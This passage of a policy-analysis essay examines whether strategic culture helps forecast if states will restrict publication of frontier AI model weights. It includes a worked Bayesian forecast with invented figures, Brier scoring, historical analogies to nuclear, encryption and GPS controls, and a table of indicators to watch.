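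The comparison is a sensible cross-state test, but the two positions are not that similar, because Britain has nuclear weapons and a closer intelligence partnership with the United States. Official policies and doctrines also partly record a country's rhetoric, so the evidence for strategic culture may overlap with the evidence for the behavior it is supposed to explain, which is the circularity Johnston criticized.

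If Beerlink's explanation is right, German practice will stay limited as long as the German debate stays cautious. Early evidence for this is mixed. In late 2024 Germany was arranging to supply Ukraine with 4,000 AI-guided strike drones from the German company Helsing, so the threat from Russia seems to be weakening this caution too.

Public opinion data offer only modest support for the idea that strategic culture predicts how states will use AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including Britain, Germany, China and the United States. Attitudes to military AI differed moderately between countries, broadly in line with their geopolitical situations. In Europe, for example, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI. The best predictor of support was whether a person thought AI in general was beneficial.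 Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in all nine countries.

All this work is about how armed forces use AI, so it doesn't help predict whether Britain or Germany would let a company publish its best model.

### A worked forecast

Solingen and Malnight recommend Bayesian methods, in which a forecaster states a starting probability and changes it as evidence arrives. The following figures are invented to show how this works.

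A forecast of whether a state will restrict its best model's weights within a year needs a strict definition of "restrict", such as a binding law or order that stops the country's leading developer from publishing the weights of its strongest model. A private request from officials wouldn't count, though it might have the same effect. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* notes that choices in coding weapons programmes can decide the result, and the same is true of definitions in forecasts.

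The forecaster starts with a 30% chance that the state will restrict the weights. Then the state's security agency begins testing the developer's models for hacking ability. The forecaster thinks such tests are three times as likely if the state is going to restrict the weights, say 60% against 20%. Out of 100 such states, 18 of the 30 that restrict the weights would run tests, as would 14 of the 70 that don't. Of the 32 states that run tests, 18 would restrict the weights, so the forecast rises to 56%.

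Now suppose the new evidence is instead a cultural reading, that the state's leaders have always valued both openness and security. This is as likely to be true of a state that restricts as of one that doesn't. If it is true of 60% of each group, it applies to 18 of the 30 that restrict and 42 of the 70 that don't. Of those 60 states, 18 restrict, which is still 30%, so the reading doesn't change the forecast even if it is accurate.

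The Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures how well a forecast did:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always forecasts 50% gets 0.25. These are the scores for the two forecasts, using the exact figure of 56.25% for the higher one:

| Forecast | Score if the state restricts | Score if it does not |
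|---|---|---|
| 56%, after the evidence about testing | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 30%, after the cultural reading | 0.49 | 0.09 |

A single result can therefore favour the forecaster who did not update on the evidence. If the evidence about testing is as informative as assumed, about 9 of every 16 states that run tests will restrict. Over those 16 cases, the higher forecast would have an average Brier score of 0.246 and the lower one 0.315, where lower scores are better, so it takes a series of forecasts to show the advantage of updating.

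The starting figure matters too, and 30% may be too high. China, France, the United Arab Emirates and South Korea did not forbid their companies to publish weights from 2023 to 2026, which makes 16 state-years without a ban. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event by adding one imagined case of each outcome to the record, which gives (0 + 1) ÷ (16 + 2), or about 6% a year. The same evidence about testing would raise that only to 15%. But none of these states was leading in those years, so their record is a poor guide to what a leader would do.

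Some evidence suggests that forecasters improve when they learn how accurate they were. Miller (2021) studied close to 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions between 1957 and 1966. Nearly 80% of those that could be tested were correct. The assessments were very inaccurate in the late 1950s and very accurate in the 1960s, which Miller attributes mainly to learning from early failures. The overall figure is less impressive if most of the countries were never going to seek a bomb, but the improvement is encouraging. States make decisions about AI models much more often than they decide to build a bomb, so forecasters should be able to learn faster.

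### How far AI resembles earlier technologies

Anyone who has a model's weights can easily copy them, and a government can't recall the copies. By contrast, a supplier that regrets selling a reactor can stop providing fuel, and Washington could have resumed degrading the GPS signal after 2000. A government that is unsure about a model can withhold the weights now and still release them later. This should make a nervous government more cautious than the release formula implies, and more cautious than states were about technologies they could later restrict.

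Companies hold frontier AI technology. Payne dates this to the 1990s, when rich internet companies began to displace the Pentagon at the centre of AI research. When Congress was writing rules for the atomic bomb in 1946, the American government had built the weapon and owned it. With AI, a forecaster has to predict both whether a company wants to publish and whether the state will let it.

Leads in AI are also short, since a follower can match a rival's public model within months. By comparison, Britain kept its ban on exporting cotton machinery for nearly seventy years, and the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. A rule that takes a year to write may protect a model that competitors have already overtaken. Any forecast about a state's "best model" therefore needs a date and a method for identifying that model.

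Payne adds that, unlike with nuclear weapons, a country could break an agreement on military AI without secret plants, because it might be "one upload away" from turning a human-controlled weapon into an autonomous one. He is right about using AI but less so about making it, since the data centres that train the strongest models are large enough to study from space. Controlling who makes models still looks somewhat like controlling enrichment plants.

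Some older cases are still useful for forecasting how states will treat frontier AI. Encryption is the closest match to published model weights, because it was also software that private programmers could copy, and the American government gave up most of its controls once foreigners had equivalents. GPS resembles a model that a company runs on its own servers, since the owner can change or withdraw the service. Reactor sales help show how buyers depend on suppliers. Payne compares buying military AI to leasing a car whose bonnet the driver never opens, and buyers who need constant upgrades are exposed to the supplier. Gunpowder is an older parallel, with saltpetre in the place of chips and the recipe in the place of models, because the Song could control tons of saltpetre more easily than a recipe.

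Kroenig's work on sensitive nuclear assistance applies only in part to frontier AI, and the legends about silkworms don't help. He found that states helped the enemies of their enemies, and one could expect the same when a government gives selected partners early access to a model. But weights that anyone can download help friends and enemies alike, so a shared enemy can't explain their release.

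### Indicators to watch

The indicators below are for the question in the worked forecast, whether a state will stop its leading developer from publishing weights.

| Indicator | What to look for | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Gap to the leader | The state's best model catches up with its main rival's | Up |
| Foreign availability | Developers elsewhere publish weights of similar quality | Down |
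| Serious misuse incident | Criminals or terrorists do real damage with a published model | Up, most if the damage is at home |
| Allied pressure | A protecting power restricts its own open models and asks others to follow | Up for states that depend on it |
| Company finances | The developer lists its shares or comes to rely on selling access | Slightly down, but up for weights staying private |

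The gap needs careful interpretation because open models trail further in hacking than on general benchmarks. Governments worry most about hacking, so a state's progress in closing that gap should raise the forecast more than similar progress in essay writing. The top-ten condition in China's draft catalogue makes the gap an unusually direct indicator.

A demonstration of misuse may be enough to prompt a government to act, even without an attack. The American directive of June 2026 followed a demonstration by researchers. It concerned a model on a company's own servers, so an incident with a closed model could lead a government to restrict access to such models while leaving published weights unrestricted. The forecast probability of restrictions on published weights should rise most after an attack that used downloaded weights.

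Allied pressure matters little for China but could be decisive for the Emirates, which need American chips. In 2026 Washington was exempting open-weight models from its own review, so it had few demands to make of its allies. Any change would probably appear first in the United States, then some months later in South Korea or France.

Company finances affect both how many Chinese weights will be available and whether Beijing will ban their release. If investors persuade Moonshot to keep its best weights private, outsiders will have fewer Chinese weights to download, and Beijing will have less reason to ban releases.

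The indicators are not independent. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of restriction at 30%, and thinks that a narrower gap doubles the odds and that the disappearance of foreign equivalents doubles them again. Applying both doublings raises the forecast to 63%. But when a state overtakes everyone else, both things happen at once, so the forecaster has counted one event twice. Doubling the odds once gives 46%.

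Nobody has enough cases to say how much each indicator should count. Forecasters will have to write down their guesses, score them against the outcomes and adjust, as Miller's analysts apparently did.

### Where culture may still help

Strategic culture may still help forecast the form of a policy. A forecaster who knew that American officials like to call controls voluntary, or that Japanese governments avoid naming an enemy, could have guessed much of the wording of recent rules. National AI strategies show something similar on a larger scale. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, coded the goals, methods and principles in 74 of them. Seventy-one supported national research and 68 endorsed ethical use of AI. The strategies differed much more over human rights, public participation and principles such as diversity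 and inclusion.

One would expect this if competition pushes governments in the same direction and tradition affects the values they profess. But Faveri and Bhasin didn't measure culture, and differences in wealth or political system could produce the same pattern. They also worry that some governments may adopt ethical language in their strategies without acting on it. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, cautions that policy texts are better evidence of what a government intends than of what it does. A forecast based on culture could therefore correctly predict the values a government professes but be wrong about its policies.

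The legal form of a state's controls also has a simpler explanation than culture, because governments tend to reuse the laws they have. China already had an export catalogue, and the United States already had letters requiring licences. To show that culture adds something, a theorist would have to predict a feature of a new rule that nobody could have guessed from the old ones. One test would be to remove the country names from several governments' justifications and see whether a reader who knew only their strategic traditions matched them to countries more accurately than a reader who knew only their export laws.

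Culture could probably matter most by affecting how quickly a state acts. Desch allowed that it might explain why a state adjusts slowly, and Japan's long retreat from its arms export ban looks like an example. A six-month delay makes little difference for a technology that changes over decades, but it could for frontier AI. Suppose two governments both want to restrict a model with a four-month lead, and one can act within a week while the other spends six months consulting. By then, the slower government's rivals have an equivalent model, and it has no reason left to restrict. The two states would have different policies even though they wanted the same thing.

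A forecaster would have to show that a state's delay came from its strategic culture and not from its constitution or a coalition partner. Germany reversed its policy on weapons for Ukraine two days after the invasion in February 2022, although its antimilitarist tradition might have suggested months of hesitation.
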